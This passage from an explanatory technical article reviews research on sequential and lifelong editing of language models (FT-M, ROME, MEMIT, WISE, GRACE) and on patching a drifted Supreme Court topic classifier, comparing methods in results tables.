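### Long sequences of edits

Most early tests covered one or a few edits, checked under favourable conditions. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods on questions that a language model had answered wrongly. Under realistic conditions, the methods succeeded on 38.5% of the questions on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

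One reason was teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester supplies the correct answer along with the question, and the model predicts each token from the correct ones before it, so a mistake in the first token can't cause one in the second. Earlier tests also cut answers off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any nonsense that followed.

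Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits in sequence. The table gives averages over three language models under realistic conditions.

| Method | What it changes | Edited questions answered correctly | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Existing weights, by fine-tuning | 40.5% | 9.3% |
| ROME | Selected weights | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| MEMIT | Selected weights | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| WISE | An additional set of weights, used when needed | 10.9% | 9.7% |
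| GRACE | Nothing in the base model | 1.8% | 100% |

GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but left nearly all the mistakes in place. A separate test with single edits helps explain why. GRACE succeeded 99.2% of the time when the test repeated the edit's exact wording and cut the answer to the correct length. Adding ordinary task instructions to the question reduced this to 0.3%. The extra words probably moved the activations outside the radius, much as the second jacket fell outside the smallest radius.

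GRACE also produced unwanted text after correct answers, which can't happen with a classifier that outputs a single label. The radius problem could still affect such a classifier, because every new photograph differs a little from the corrected one.

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) used a much longer sequence of edits in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They collected 506,035 questions and answers from changes to the public database Wikidata between February and July 2024, and updated five language models in eight batches. In a detailed test on one model, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE avoided collapse, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen to that of the unedited model.

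The best method stored every new question and answer, found the two most similar to each incoming question, and added them to the prompt. It was nearly perfect on the stored questions and answered 78.64% of reworded ones correctly, although it could double the time per answer. The method became worse at rewordings of older questions as the memory filled up. *HoReN* (2026), a paper on another memory-based editor, also notes that choosing the right correction becomes harder as more of them accumulate close together.

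Ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added weights also did better than the specialised editors. Averaging the weights from successive batches made fine-tuning more stable, and the averaged version overtook plain fine-tuning after about 100,000 edits.

Methods that change weights have since improved a great deal. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that older versions typically degrade after a few hundred edits, while versions that account for earlier edits last for thousands. Its own method kept working for tens of thousands. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tested a weight editor called StableEdit on sequences of 500,000 and 2 million edits. On the 500,000-edit sequence, StableEdit beat the earlier method UltraEdit on every reported measure for three language models.

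A long sequence of edits therefore no longer requires a frozen base. Gates still have the advantage that they can leave unrelated answers exactly as they were, but this helps little if the corrections don't apply when needed. Other methods can have the same problem. In a test with 8,000 edits, *HiEdit* (2026) found that some methods scored well on locality largely because their edits had failed.

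### Editing a classifier after a drift

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested a drifted classifier in one of their experiments. They trained a transformer to sort US Supreme Court documents into 11 topics using cases from 1946 to 1982, then gave it 931 later cases. To strengthen the drift, they merged some topics in the training data, such as "First Amendment" into "Civil Rights", but kept them separate in the later cases. The classifier correctly classified 99% of a set of older documents and 55% of the later ones.

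Each method corrected the classifier whenever it made a mistake, so the last column of the table estimates test-then-train accuracy from the number of corrections. This assumes that each of the 931 cases appeared once and that every error led to one edit.

| Method | Older cases right | Corrected cases right at the end | Later cases right on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 99% | – | 55% |
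| Fine-tuning | 52% | 52% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning, with retraining on past edits | 67% | 83% | 57% |
| Defer | 33% | 41% | 46% |
| GRACE | 81% | 82% | 59% |

The experiment was designed to measure the balance between old cases and corrected ones, and GRACE had the best balance. But GRACE raised accuracy on newly arriving cases by only about four percentage points and lowered it on older cases by 18. Its 381 corrections needed 252 entries, so most corrections covered few other documents. Many old answers changed even though the base weights did not, because old documents fell inside the radii of the new entries.

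Defer is the method most similar to a gated patch. It has a small learned gate and a small network whose output replaces a layer's output. It did not preserve old accuracy best in Hartvigsen and colleagues' results table, although their text says it did. Defer trained only on mistakes, one at a time, so its gate had no examples of cases to leave alone. Transformer-Patcher failed in a similar way without its memory. Kauschke and Lehmann's gate trains on every labelled case in a batch, including those the base classifier gets right, which is probably a large advantage.

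Patching has almost the same scope problem as model editing. A gate has to send new errors to the patch and exclude similar cases that the classifier still gets right, and near misses test this much better than random inputs do. Scores from tests on single facts are a poor guide to patching because they weight every edit equally, however many future inputs it affects. An owner needs test-then-train accuracy on all incoming cases and accuracy on old kinds of input that may still appear.

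Editing may still be useful alongside a patch. If the shop's classifier keeps rejecting one popular jacket, a stored correction with a small radius could fix that error before there are enough labels to train a patch. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend correcting each mistake immediately with a new neuron, then fine-tuning the original model on the accumulated mistakes and removing the neurons.
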